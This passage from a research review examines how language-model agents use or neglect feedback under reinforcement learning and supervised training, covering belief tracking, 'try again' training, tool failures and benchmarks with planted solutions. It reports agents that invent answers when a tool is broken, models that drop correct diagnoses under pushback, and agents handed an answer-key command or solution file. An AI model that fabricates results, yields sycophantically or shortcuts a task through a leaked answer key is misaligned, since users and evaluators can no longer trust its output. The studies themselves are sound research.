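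The reward for a turn is the logarithm of the probability that the teacher would take the same action. Lifting cup 2 or cup 4 scores about 0. Answering "cup 4" scores −7.42 whether or not the cylinder is there, so a lucky guess is no longer rewarded. The teacher also considers how often the agent's answers have been right, and waits for more evidence where they have been unreliable.

At each point in an episode, the algorithm samples several turns and reinforces those that score above the average of the others. These turns all follow from the same evidence, so the algorithm no longer gives opposite credit to the identical gains in a lucky and an unlucky episode. Accuracy rose by an average of 17.1 points over the untrained models across the three models and three benchmarks. Training on the final result with GRPO and PPO lowered it by 1.0 and 5.1 points, respectively.

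The reward does not depend on the agent's belief line. To test whether it should, Sin and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3-VL-4B with a reward for accurate belief lines, a reward for good actions, or both. The table gives each version's accuracy.

| Reward in training | HiddenGames (%) | Pro-Worlds (%) | RoboQuest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained, writing a belief line) | 24.5 | 18.2 | 34.0 |
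| Belief line only | 24.6 | 14.6 | 19.7 |
| Action only | 35.3 | 23.9 | 55.5 |
| Belief line and action | 35.9 | 21.7 | 45.8 |

Rewarding only the belief line brought no gain and lowered scores on two benchmarks. Rewarding only the action was enough, and adding the belief reward did not help. Repeated training runs of this method differ by up to about 4 points, so the gap between the two versions with an action reward is clearly larger than noise only on RoboQuest. The run that rewarded only the belief line also dropped a rule that excludes actions the teacher would reject, so it differs from the others in more than the reward.

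Adding the belief reward made the agent's beliefs more accurate. Its line was exact on 57% of HiddenGames turns with both rewards, compared with 39% with the action reward alone. But with both rewards, the agent answered almost every time its line named a single answer: on 98% of such turns when the evidence left only one answer and on 95% when it left several. With the action reward alone, the figures were 83% and 44%. The more accurate beliefs therefore didn't lead to better decisions, because the agent almost always answered even when its belief was wrong.

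The action reward mainly stopped the agents from answering while their own line still named several possibilities. When it did and the evidence was insufficient, the trained agents answered on 0.1–2.2% of turns, compared with 3–68% for the untrained models. In the cups task and two similar ones, the trained agents still answered on about 79% of turns when their line named one answer, whether or not the evidence supported that answer. Their decisions therefore follow the line closely. Editing the line before the agent acts would show whether it causes the decision or only reflects something else that does.

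Training did not make the agents better at choosing steps. On HiddenGames, their first step from a given state raised the posterior probability of the right answer by 14.8 points, compared with 15.6 for the untrained models. The agents also did not get better overall at reading the evidence. On HiddenGames, they gained 26.7 points of accuracy by answering with more evidence, but lost 8.5 because they were less accurate at the same level of evidence.

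Once the agents waited, misreading became the main obstacle. On HiddenGames, only 65.7% of the trained agents' answers were right when the evidence was sufficient. Across the three benchmarks, wrong answers given with sufficient evidence rose from 2–4% of episodes to 10–15%. The trained agents fail more here mostly because they reach long, complicated histories that the untrained ones rarely see, rather than because training damaged their reading. After two steps in the cups-like tasks, when the evidence was sufficient and the agents' line named one answer, trained and untrained agents were right about equally often, at 68–73% and 70–76% respectively.

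### Information in the activations that the choice doesn't follow

An agent's written belief may leave out something the model has worked out. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) used linear probes to look for such information in three off-the-shelf models, two from the Qwen2.5 family and GPT-OSS-20B. In one task, the agent crosses a five-by-five grid and sees only the neighbouring cells. They defined the value of each move by the shortest remaining path to the goal on the map revealed so far, and fitted a probe to predict these values from the model's activations. In the other task, online shopping, they estimated the value of clicking on a product by letting the model continue 40 times from there.

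On the grid, the probe ranked the best move first while the model chose a worse one in 34.2–58.3% of states, and the opposite happened in at most 1.8%. In the shopping task, where the comparison was between two products, the probe was right and the model wrong in 39.8–43.9% of states, and the opposite happened in 8.3–12.7%. Luo and colleagues call this gap "value-policy dissociation".

In the shopping task, the models picked the better product in 49–55% of cases, about chance, while the probe did so in 80–84%. But a simple count of words shared between the request and the product was also a strong guide, so the probe may partly be detecting word overlap rather than the model's evaluation. The grid result is harder to attribute to a simple cue, because the probe still ranked moves correctly when a known obstacle made a detour necessary and straight-line distance favoured the wrong move.

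Luo and colleagues then pushed the models' activations along the probe's direction. This should change the models' choices if those choices depend on value as the probe measures it, but the effects were limited and inconsistent. Pushing along a different direction, which they learned from how activations change when an action's value changes, worked more consistently, particularly in later layers. Steering the larger Qwen model this way raised its average shopping reward from 0.358 to 0.452.

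These experiments show that the models choose actions without using information that a simple readout can recover. The experiments don't establish that the models formed a belief about the best action and then acted against it. Sin and colleagues have stronger evidence on that point, because their agents wrote that several answers were possible and then picked one.

### Holding firm against irrelevant input

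An agent can also fail by changing its belief when it shouldn't. Xu and colleagues test for this with BeliefTrack, a benchmark in which the model receives evidence turn by turn and lists the hypotheses that still fit. A program computes the correct list at every turn. In one task, the model looks for the rule behind a set of number triples. In the other, it diagnoses a fault in a circuit with a battery, a switch and two resistors, and either resistor may be open or short-circuited. A current in the main line rules out the battery and the switch, which leaves four possible faults. If no current flows through the first resistor, two remain. A voltage across that resistor then leaves only the possibility that it is open.

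The benchmark measures three failures. Failed Stay means the evidence adds nothing new but the model's list is wrong. Failed Update means a correction changes the right list but the model doesn't give the new one. Failed Isolation means the model gives the right list from the evidence alone but a wrong one after the researchers add an irrelevant message, such as flattery, an appeal to authority or time pressure. Of these messages, appeals to authority did the most damage.

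| Qwen3.5-9B | Failed Stay (%) | Failed Update (%) | Failed Isolation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number rules, before training | 47.0 | 60.0 | 83.7 |
| Number rules, after training on number rules | 6.0 | 8.0 | 18.6 |
| Circuits, before training | 43.2 | 62.7 | 95.4 |
| Circuits, after training on number rules | 20.0 | 21.4 | 34.9 |

These rates are high partly because Xu and colleagues ran each case three times and counted it as a failure if any run failed. If runs were independent, a rate of 60% would correspond to about 26% per run. The names of the first two failures are misleading. A model that started with the wrong list and kept it counts as a Failed Stay, although its answer didn't change. A Failed Update may mean that the model kept its old list or that it changed to the wrong one. Failed Isolation is the clearest of the three because the model must first get the answer right without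 the irrelevant message.

The training in the table is reinforcement learning, but it rewards the belief directly. The reward is the overlap between the model's list and the correct one, so listing two faults when only one is still possible scores 1/2. This training made the models more responsive to corrections and less swayed by irrelevant messages, which were absent from training. In BeliefTrack the list is the final answer, so the model never has to decide when to stop or what to do with its belief. The result is therefore consistent with Sin and colleagues' finding that a belief reward alone brings no gain.

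An agent should keep its belief after flattery but revise it after a correction, and a belief consistency score can't distinguish these cases. Training for steadiness also carries a risk. Xu and colleagues warn that a model that filters out too much may stop responding to legitimate feedback, since real users mix evidence with emotion and social cues. For example, a patient who anxiously mentions weight loss is still reporting a symptom.

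### Which failure each study shows

| Study | Failure | Comparison with outcome-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Leong and colleagues | Absorbing evidence, in cases chosen for it | Present with and without reinforcement learning, but no rates |
| Strüber and colleagues | Absorbing evidence, with question quality controlled | None for belief updates |
| Auzina and colleagues | Absorbing evidence, in a milder form | Success up, belief updates about the same |
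| Sin and colleagues | Acting on evidence, and so stopping the search too early; absorbing it once agents wait | Premature answers about as common |
| Luo and colleagues | Acting on evidence, if the models use what the probe finds | None |
| Xu and colleagues | Absorbing evidence, and reacting to what isn't evidence | None |

None of these studies shows outcome-based reinforcement learning making an agent's beliefs less responsive to new evidence. But the two that come closest to testing this, Twenty Questions and the visual tasks, give the agent little early context to exploit. In Twenty Questions, for example, the rules give no clue to the secret word. Zou and colleagues' medical agent could often get the diagnosis right without a useful reply, so training could reward it for relying on the opening history. A direct test of their claim would need the same kind of belief readings, before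 and after training, on a task where a guess from the opening context is right as often.

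## Comparing training methods: when reinforcement learning makes agents less responsive and when more

Reinforcement learning can make a language model more or less likely to revise its answer after feedback. Models trained with one attempt per problem tend to repeat their answer when told it is wrong, while models trained on the same problems with a chance to try again learn to revise. Several groups have held the task fixed and varied the training, and their results suggest that the most important factor is whether an agent can earn the reward without using the feedback.

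### Repeating an answer known to be wrong

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on maths problems with PPO, basing the reward on a single answer to each problem. They then gave it up to five turns per problem, asking it to try again after each wrong answer. On nearly 70% of the problems it failed in all five turns, it gave exactly the same answer every time. It solved about 80% of the problems within five turns, so this happened on roughly 14% of all problems.

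This is a clearer fault than the medical agent's high belief consistency, because an agent should assign zero probability to an answer it knows is wrong.

Liu and colleagues also compared publicly available models before and after reinforcement learning, and the share of new answers across turns fell in all of them. It fell from 78.0% to 65.7% in a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and from 38.0% to 15.4% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with Dr. GRPO, another variant. It fell less, from 57.6% to 51.7%, in a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO.

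Their explanation is that single-turn training concentrates the model's probability on fewer answers. If a model ignores the feedback, the chance that two of its answers match is

$$\mathrm{Coll}(q) = \sum_y q(y \mid x)^2 \ge e^{-H(q)},$$

where q(y | x) is the probability of answer y to question x and H(q) is the entropy of the answers. Suppose a model gives one answer half the time and five others 10% of the time each. Two of its answers match with probability 0.30. If training raises the favourite to 90% and leaves two others at 5%, the probability is about 0.82.

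On this account, the untrained model may not have used the feedback either. Its answers varied because it spread probability over several answers, and training removed that variety. One could test this by comparing the answers a model gives after "try again" with those it gives to the same question in separate conversations. If answers repeat as often in the first set as in the second, both before and after training, the model never used the feedback, and single-turn training only exposed this by making its answers less varied.

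### Training with a chance to revise

Liu and colleagues then trained the model on the same maths problems with up to five turns each. A correct answer ended the episode and earned the reward. After a wrong answer, the model received a message such as "Try again". The message contains no hint about the mistake, so any existing set of questions with known answers can be used this way.

After "try again" training, the 3-billion-parameter model solved 88.5% of the maths problems within five tries, compared with 79.7% after single-turn training and 52.3% before either. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, single-turn training on maths lowered the model's score from 75.2% to 66.8%, while "try again" training raised it to 85.2%. MMLU questions have four options, so an agent that never repeated a wrong choice or gave an invalid answer would be right by its fourth try. The model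 with "try again" training must therefore still have done one or the other on some questions. The paper is unclear about how the single-turn model was tested, because it describes the model both as taking five turns and as giving five independent answers.

More varied answers could explain much of this improvement without any better understanding of feedback, and some of the training runs penalised repetition directly. A more specific test compared five-turn training using the "try again" message with training using a blank prompt in its place, and the message raised peak performance by over 8%. But the model gets another turn only after a wrong answer, so it can learn that even a blank prompt means it was wrong. The test therefore measures the benefit of telling the model so explicitly.

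Chung, Du and Fu (2025), in *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning*, ran a similar comparison with a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model. They trained two versions with PPO on the same 8,000 problems. One version had a single attempt at each problem, and the other had a random number from one to five. After a wrong answer, the second version's prompt included a notice that the answer was wrong and the number of attempts left. The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks.

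| Training | One attempt (%) | Two attempts (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 42.3 | 43.2 | 0.9 |
| One to five attempts | 45.6 | 52.5 | 6.9 |

With four attempts, the multi-attempt model reached 53.8%. A second attempt corrected about 13% of its errors, but less than 2% of the single-attempt model's. The multi-attempt model made fewer errors on its first attempt, so a worse start can't explain its larger gain. But Chung and colleagues don't report how much the untrained model gains from a second attempt, so single-attempt training may have weakened the model's ability to revise or left an already weak ability unchanged. The multi-attempt model also trained on more answers per problem.

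### Feedback from a teacher

Feedback can explain what went wrong instead of only ruling out one answer, as "try again" does. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) paired a student model with a teacher that could see the solution. The teacher commented on each wrong answer without revealing the right one, and the student earned a reward if it solved the problem within the turn limit. Because the teacher had the solution, it didn't need to be more capable than the student and could be a copy of it. In a check on existing models, teachers gave the answer away in about 0.3% of cases.

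They trained Gemini 2.5 Flash this way on maths alone, then tested it on other subjects. The model still had a teacher in the first three rows of the table, but not in the ten tasks in the last row, which include mazes, Wordle and finding out a user's preferences.

| Task | Starting model | After single-turn training | After teacher dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) | 20.47 | 20.47 | 23.56 |
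| Codeforces (programming) | 33.33 | 32.77 | 37.03 |
| Linguini (language puzzles) | 42.00 | 42.35 | 56.00 |
| Average of these three | 31.93 | 31.86 | 38.86 |
| Average of ten tasks without a teacher | 48.77 | 48.34 | 53.54 |

The last row averages the published scores for the ten tasks. The paper's own averages are about two points lower, but the gaps between the models are similar. Two tasks, mazes and a word-grouping puzzle, account for two thirds of the gain over the starting model. Single-turn training changed the average score little, though it lowered the score for finding out a user's preferences from 29.32 to 27.40 and raised the score for decoding circuits from 17.92 to 31.85.

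Gemini 2.5 Flash was already unresponsive before single-turn reinforcement learning, and these results do not show that the training made it less responsive. On one differential equation, the starting model gave the same wrong answer three times despite specific corrections, the third time with no visible reasoning. Google had already used reinforcement learning to train this model, so the example can't show where the behaviour came from.

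The clearest evidence that teacher dialogues improve the use of feedback comes from a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B. Single-turn reinforcement learning and supervised training on worked solutions raised its first-attempt accuracy about as much as teacher dialogues did, but only the model trained on dialogues extended its lead with each further turn. Better first answers therefore can't explain its advantage, though they might explain the result of the MediQ ablation.

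All these methods risk teaching a model to give way whenever somebody disagrees, like the medical models that abandoned correct diagnoses in Fang and colleagues' tests. In training, feedback arrives only after a wrong answer and the teacher always knows the solution, so changing the answer is always the right response. Klissarov and colleagues raise the possibility of such sycophancy but leave it to future work.

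### Imitation and reward

Supervised training has a model imitate example runs, so the model never trains on the consequences of its own mistakes. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with reinforcement learning on questions about places in Beijing. The agent had 12 tools, including one for finding a phone number from a pair of coordinates. Both versions started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One learned to imitate successful runs, while the other trained with GRPO, with 80% of the reward given for a correct answer and 20% for the right format.

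They then disrupted one tool at a time, making it name a replacement, return an error message without advice, or return nothing. The table averages the final results over three tools. The switching score is 1 when the agent abandons the broken tool after one call, and falls by a factor of about 2.7 with each repeated call.

| | Starting model | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
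| Accuracy with normal replies (%) | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Accuracy when the reply names a replacement (%) | 23.1 | 57.3 | 89.1 |
| Switching score when the reply names a replacement | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.99 |
| Accuracy after an error message without advice (%) | 22.2 | 55.3 | 67.7 |
| Switching score after an error message without advice | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Accuracy after an empty reply (%) | 19.8 | 55.2 | 62.5 |

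When the reply to a call named a replacement, the agent trained by reinforcement learning almost always used it, while the supervised agent often continued as if its original call had worked. The starting model also switched promptly, so reinforcement learning preserved and slightly improved an existing ability that supervised training largely removed.

Lv and colleagues conclude that both kinds of training made agents progressively worse at adapting to ambiguous replies. For empty replies, the result depends on how the loss is measured. An empty reply lowered accuracy by about 10 points in the starting model and by 29 points after reinforcement learning. As a share of normal accuracy, the loss stayed at about a third, because the starting model was normally right only 29% of the time and had few correct answers to lose.

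The switching score after an error message is better evidence for their conclusion, because it measures behaviour directly. It fell from 0.57 to 0.37 with reinforcement learning, although the agent became much more accurate overall. The starting model's higher score may partly reflect indiscriminate tool use, since that model made about 3.7 calls per question on normal tasks, compared with 2.7 for the trained agent. Still, the same training run seems to have made the agent better at following explicit advice and worse at working around an unexplained failure on its own.

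The two agents also failed differently when a necessary tool broke and no replacement existed. In the cases Lv and colleagues describe, the supervised agent treated the error as an ordinary result, while the agent trained by reinforcement learning acknowledged that the tool was unavailable but made up an answer anyway. Every training question had an answer, so training never rewarded the agent for declining to answer.

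Supervised training does not always make agents ignore feedback. Lv and colleagues added example runs in which a tool's reply changed unexpectedly and the agent recovered. This cut the supervised agent's loss when redirected to another tool from 45.3 points to 5.3 on their summary measure, which gives larger losses than the averages in the table. Adding only the examples with changed replies cut it to 3.2. The original supervised agent therefore did badly largely because its examples never required a change of plan. The agent trained by reinforcement learning, by contrast, had received basic error codes whenever a call failed during training.

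The bandit experiments in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* support the same conclusion. A bandit is a choice among, say, ten buttons, each giving a random reward around its own unknown average. The model presses one button at a time, 50 times, and can read the earlier rewards. Before reinforcement learning, the Gemma 2 models were greedy, settling on the best of the few buttons they had tried. With ten buttons, the 2-billion-parameter model tried only 40% of them, and the larger models tried 65%. The smallest model also had a frequency bias, pressing whichever button appeared most often in its history even if that button gave low rewards.

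Both habits, trying too few buttons and favouring the one most frequent in the history, existed before any reinforcement learning on the task, and training on the payoffs reduced them. The small model tried 12% more of the buttons after 30,000 updates. At 10,000 updates it was trying fewer than at the start, so stopping there would have suggested that reinforcement learning reduces exploration. When the history repeated a button no more than ten times, training reduced how often the model chose the most frequent button from 70% to 35%, but the bias remained strong with more repetitions.

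Supervised training on examples from the upper-confidence-bound algorithm worked even better. This algorithm favours buttons that have given high rewards or that it has rarely tried. A model trained to imitate it did about as well as the algorithm. In these examples, unlike in the original tool-use runs, each choice depends on the rewards so far, so a model has to use the feedback to imitate them well.

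In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained one agent by supervised learning and another by reinforcement learning on the same 200 search problems. They tested both agents and the starting model on 100 "bridge questions", such as the nationality of a film's director, where the agent must find the director's name before it can search for the nationality. With 64 attempts at each question, the starting model solved 77 at least once, the supervised agent 73 and the agent trained by reinforcement learning 81.

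The gain over the starting model is small enough to be chance, with five questions newly solved and one lost. The difference between the two trained agents is more convincing, because the agent trained with reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the supervised agent did not, while the reverse was true of only one. Zhai and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mainly improved how the agent combined the information it retrieved, which is the opposite of neglecting evidence. Its choice of searches changed less. This pattern resembles Zou and colleagues' training curves, in which belief tracking improved a little and action selection did not.

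### Gains that depend on having enough turns

A higher success rate can mean that an agent solves new problems, solves the same ones more reliably, or makes better use of a long interaction. Zhai and colleagues introduced Pass@(k,T) to separate these possibilities. It is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds when each can last at most T turns. If an agent succeeds in 10% of its attempts of up to 24 turns, Pass@(8,24) is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. Raising k gives the agent more fresh starts, while raising T gives it more chances to respond to feedback within an attempt.

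In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) kept k at 8 and varied T. They trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on four tasks: crossing the grid in Frozen Lake, writing programs with unit tests (DeepCoder-MT), calling software tools (BFCL) and querying databases (InterCode-SQL). The table gives success rates for the 4-billion-parameter model with a quarter of the turns and with all of them.

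| Task (full limit) | Quarter, untrained (%) | Quarter, trained (%) | Full, untrained (%) | Full, trained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake (70) | 30.3 | 28.7 | 61.6 | 72.4 |
| DeepCoder-MT (10) | 34.0 | 29.2 | 48.3 | 59.0 |
| BFCL (24) | 3.0 | 2.5 | 26.4 | 30.2 |
| InterCode-SQL (10) | 23.1 | 23.1 | 33.5 | 46.0 |

With a quarter of the turns, training lowered success on three tasks and didn't improve it on the fourth, but with the full number of turns it helped on all four. The 8-billion-parameter model did worse after training on every task with a quarter of the turns, and better on every task with all of them. Some Frozen Lake and BFCL problems can't be solved in a quarter of the turns, but one good submission is enough on the programming and database tasks.

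Extra turns therefore helped more after training than before. On the programming task, going from a quarter of the turns to all of them added 14.3 points for the untrained model and 29.8 for the trained one. In the MediQ ablation, by contrast, removing the replies hurt performance less after training. The tests are not equivalent, though, because an extra turn gives the model another action as well as more feedback, and a second try can succeed by luck.

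To see what had improved, Zhu and colleagues compared the trained and untrained models' next actions from identical situations. In general the trained model did no better, choosing the better action in 46.8% of programming situations and 42.8% of those in Frozen Lake. After a deliberately introduced error, it chose the better action in 67.3% of programming situations and 65.7% of those in Frozen Lake. When both models continued from the same broken program, the trained one succeeded 38.5% of the time and the untrained one 22.9%.

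The tool-calling task gives the most direct evidence about how models respond to feedback. The trained and untrained models were given the same 191 unfinished attempts, each ending in a failed tool call, and had to make the next call. The trained model corrected the error in 41.4% of cases and the untrained one in 27.2%. Because the histories were identical, better earlier questions or a better first judgement can't explain the trained model's advantage.

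The reward may explain why early actions got worse while recovery improved. It was the same whether the agent succeeded on the second turn or the last, so training did little to encourage early success. Zhu and colleagues tested this with BudgetMix, a version of the training that varies the turn limit from problem to problem and tells the agent the limit. With a quarter of the turns, the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate on the programming task was 38.1% after BudgetMix, compared with 29.2% after ordinary GRPO, and it did not lose accuracy at the full limit. Outcome-based reinforcement learning had made the agent depend on extra turns, and varying the turn limit largely removed that dependence.

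### What separates the cases

Four differences might explain why reinforcement learning helps in some of these experiments and not in others. Only the first has strong experimental support.

| Difference | Did anyone vary it in training? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Whether training included feedback | Yes | Comparisons by Liu, Chung, Klissarov and their colleagues; Lv and colleagues' changed example runs |
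| Whether early context is enough to earn the reward | No | Inferred from differences between tasks |
| How explicit the feedback is | Barely, in the "try again" and blank prompts | Lv and colleagues varied it in testing |
| The starting model | Yes, but several properties changed at once | Results across model families and sizes |

Including feedback in training can't be enough to keep an agent responsive to it, because Zou and colleagues' medical agent received replies throughout its training and still came to depend on them less. The maths problems contain all the information needed to solve them, so whether early context contains enough information in principle can't be decisive either.

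A better explanation may be that the tasks differ in whether an agent can earn the reward by keeping its first judgement. In the maths experiments, the agent gets another turn only when its first answer was wrong, so repeating that answer earns nothing. In the medical consultation, the questions continue even when the agent's first judgement was right, and an agent that keeps it earns the full reward.

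The earlier toy model of revision shows how much this could matter. With p again the chance that the first judgement is right, and r and s the chances that a revision corrects a wrong one or spoils a right one, the learning signals for revising are

$$\text{asked every time: } (1-p)\,r - p\,s \qquad\qquad \text{asked only after an error: } (1-p)\,r.$$

If p is 0.6 and both r and s are 0.2, the first signal is −0.04 and the second is +0.08, so the same agent would learn to stick to its answer in the first setting and to revise it in the second.

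SCoRe, an earlier method that also trains models over several attempts, supports this reasoning. Chung and colleagues note that it prompts the model for another attempt without checking whether the previous one was right. This gives the model a strong incentive to copy its first answer, and SCoRe needs a careful two-stage procedure to prevent this.

The explanation also fits the bandit, where the button names give no clue to the payoffs, and the bridge questions, where the agent usually can't make the second search without reading the result of the first. But it doesn't explain why the agent's switching score after unexplained errors fell in the tool-use experiment, where the agent couldn't guess the anonymised phone numbers and place names. Training had rarely rewarded it for finding a substitute tool, so the type of feedback it practised on probably matters as well.

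How much responsiveness an agent can gain or lose in training depends on the starting model. Lv and colleagues' model already followed explicit advice, and reinforcement learning preserved this. Gemini 2.5 Flash initially tended to repeat itself, and teacher dialogues made it do so less. But models also differ in size, knowledge and earlier training, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of initial skill at using feedback.

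A direct test could keep the medical consultation the same and change only the training cases. One agent would train on all the cases, and another only on those where the untrained agent's guess from the opening history is usually wrong. If easy rewards from early context cause the neglect, the second agent should learn to rely more on the patient's replies. If it neglects them just as much, the cause is more likely to be weak questioning and updating, as in the self-locking account.

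## Benchmarks with corrections and planted clues: neglect that may not come from reinforcement learning

Agents also neglect new information in tests that don't compare them before and after reinforcement learning. Some ignore a complete solution to their task just after coming across it, and others keep their answer after the user has corrected the facts behind it. This seems to be partly because language models copy their own earlier replies, a tendency they probably have before reinforcement learning. In the one study here that trained models on conversations with corrections, outcome-based reinforcement learning made them better at using the corrections.

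### Solutions left in plain view

Engländer planted complete solutions in three benchmarks to find out whether agents would use them. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks, SWE-Bench Verified involves fixing real software, and AppWorld involves everyday chores, such as managing emails, in simulated apps. In the first two, the solution is a file called solution.sh in the agent's working directory. In AppWorld, the help page lists a command that "returns the complete solution to this task". An agent counts as having seen the solution if it appears in the output of one of the agent's commands, and as having used it if the agent refers to it in a command, for example to open the file.

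| Attempts in which the agent saw / used the solution (%) | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning effort | 81.2 / 37.1 | 98.2 / 17.4 | 97.5 / 0.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | 78.6 / 49.9 | 53.4 / 5.9 | 100.0 / 0.3 |
| Command A Reasoning, fine-tuned | 79.7 / 50.3 | 93.9 / 14.8 | 90.8 / 6.3 |

In AppWorld, all three models saw the command in over 90% of attempts and used it in under 7%. Planting the solutions raised gpt-oss-120b's success rate by 11.4 points on Terminal-Bench, but by only 2.6 on AppWorld and 1.0 on SWE-Bench.

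gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7 went through both supervised training and reinforcement learning. The version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning in the table had further training on successful runs of tasks like those in Terminal-Bench. The study doesn't test any of the models before this training, so it can't show where the neglect came from.

On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used 18% of the solutions it saw at low reasoning effort, 37% at medium and 46% at high. On AppWorld, the rate stayed close to zero at every level.

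Adding a dedicated file editor had the opposite effect on SWE-Bench. It cut the share of planted solutions that gpt-oss-120b used after seeing them from 18% to 11% in one harness and from 18% to 9% in another. But in the second harness, the editor also raised the model's success on the original tasks from 5.8% to 50.8%. An agent that can solve a task itself has less need of a planted solution, so using fewer of them doesn't necessarily mean that it pays less attention to what it sees.

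The effect of training data is less clear than the study suggests. A version of Command A Reasoning trained only on AppWorld tasks used 3.8% of the solutions it saw in AppWorld, compared with 6.9% for a version trained on more varied command-line tasks. On Terminal-Bench, the AppWorld version used the solution in 40.8% of attempts and the other version in 50.3%, but the AppWorld version saw the solution less often. Both versions used about 63% of the solutions they saw. Narrow training therefore reduced the use of solutions the model saw only on the kind of task it covered.

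### Neglect, caution or respect for the task

An agent might avoid a planted solution because it suspects a trap or thinks that using it would be cheating. For attempts in which the agent saw the solution but didn't use it, Engländer had GLM-4.7 judge the agent's reasoning in the three turns after each sighting. This turned up no suspicion of a trap, and a stated preference for the agent's own approach in at most 4.9% of these attempts. On SWE-Bench, the reasoning didn't mention the solution in over 96% of them.

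Silence in an agent's written reasoning is weak evidence, though, because the reasoning can leave out what influenced the agent's choice. Agents can also express doubt about misleading tool output and follow it anyway, as *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) reports.

The Terminal-Bench prompt provides better evidence against deliberate restraint. It included an instruction to investigate every file the agent discovered, so an agent that left solution.sh unopened was disobeying the prompt. The file's name also made almost no difference. When Engländer renamed it README.md, a name an agent has no reason to distrust, gpt-oss-120b used it in 37.5% of attempts, compared with 37.1% under the original name.

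Use of the solution also rose, from 37.1% to 53.3%, when the agent received a message on first seeing the file, prompting it to consider whether anything it had observed might be relevant to the task. With an explicit instruction to find and run the file, the rate reached 95.0%. The agent could therefore use the solution but often failed to recognise that it mattered. Even with the prompting message, it left about a third of the solutions it had seen unused, assuming it saw them as often as before.

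The AppWorld results are harder to interpret. A command that reveals the answer looks like an answer key, and a developer might well want an agent to do the chore without it. The near-zero rates on AppWorld are the most striking in the study, but they are also the least certain to reflect neglect. A fairer test would plant something the agent is clearly allowed to use, such as a note that a password has changed.

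Engländer tried to fix the problem in three ways, each using supervised examples. The first selected runs with inquisitive first turns, the second removed files partway through a task and then put them back, and the third inserted misleading turns that the agent had to recover from. None of them made agents use the planted solutions more.

### Copying earlier replies

A language model can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt by continuing their pattern. In a long task, most of the examples are the agent's own earlier replies, including its mistakes. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, call the agent's resulting tendency to repeat itself "conversational inertia".

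Their first evidence comes from attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes when the model produces the next one. While writing the tenth token of a reply, the model gave unusually high weight to tokens near the tenth position of its previous replies, as expected if it were copying them. As the history grew, the weight on the model's own replies kept rising, while the weight on the environment's messages stayed roughly stable and the weight on the initial instructions fell.

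Long histories can harm a model for other reasons, so Wan and colleagues compared two ways of shortening them. A "window" always keeps the last six turns, while a "clip" lets the history grow to 12 turns, cuts it to the latest turn and repeats, so the average length is about the same. With Qwen3-8B, the clip scored 68.9 on average across eight games and simulated tasks, compared with 64.9 for the window and 54.4 for the full history. The clip also scored 4 to 5 points higher than the window at three other matched lengths.

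This shows that average length isn't the whole explanation. But the clip alternates between short and long histories, and it deletes the environment's messages along with the agent's replies. A cleaner control deletes only the model's replies. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) cites an experiment that did this and recovered much of the accuracy that models lose in long conversations. The copying is not always harmful, however. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 150 real conversations for harm from earlier replies and found it in about 14% of turns.

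A maze experiment gives more direct evidence of copying. Wan and colleagues started an agent from the same position with one of two invented four-move histories. One history led efficiently to that position, and the other went right, left, right, left. After the bad history, agents with a six-turn window scored only 3.1 over the next 60 steps. The four bad moves soon dropped out of the window, but by then the agent had made similar moves that it could keep copying. With the clip, which regularly interrupts this copying, the score was 32.8.

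Their remedy, Context Preference Learning, trains the model without task rewards. At each step the model proposes one action from a long history and another from a short one. Where the two differ, training makes the short-history action more probable. With the clip, this raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 68.9 to 72.5, and its copying attention fell by about 11%. Llama-3.1-8B improved only from 59.2 to 59.8 with the clip, and with the full history its score fell slightly. Wan and colleagues don't claim to prove that the attention pattern causes the failures.

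Forgetting also hurts performance on some household tasks, because the agent needs to remember which places it has already searched. With a short history, success is almost impossible.

### Corrections and single-turn anchors

*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies the same habit in conversations where the user supplies facts one at a time or corrects wrong ones. In one example, the user wants the total cost of John's physical therapy. John has two two-hour sessions a week for six weeks, at $125 an hour, so the correct total is 24 × $125 = $3,000. But in an earlier reply, the model had made up an insurance policy that covers 80% of the cost, and it applied that policy in its final answer of $600.

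Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each final reply with the one before it. The two were usually very similar, and about as similar when the final answer was wrong as when it was right. A model that checked its earlier work should depart from that work more often when the work was wrong. GPT-4o also traced 70–90% of the wrong final answers to earlier replies. For the reasoning models o3 and GPT-5-mini, the figure was still over 70%. These shares are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the analysis covered only problems that the model usually solved when given all the facts at once.

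The conversation history mostly made the right answer less likely, but the models could still solve the problems. When the user added facts gradually, accuracy on a single try fell by over 20% on average, while the chance of at least one right answer in eight tries fell by less than 7%.

Their training method uses the model's behaviour in a single turn as a guide, or "anchor". They take a conversation, merge all the user's correct facts into one prompt, and keep the case only if the model does better with the merged prompt. GRPO then trains the final reply in the original conversation with the reward

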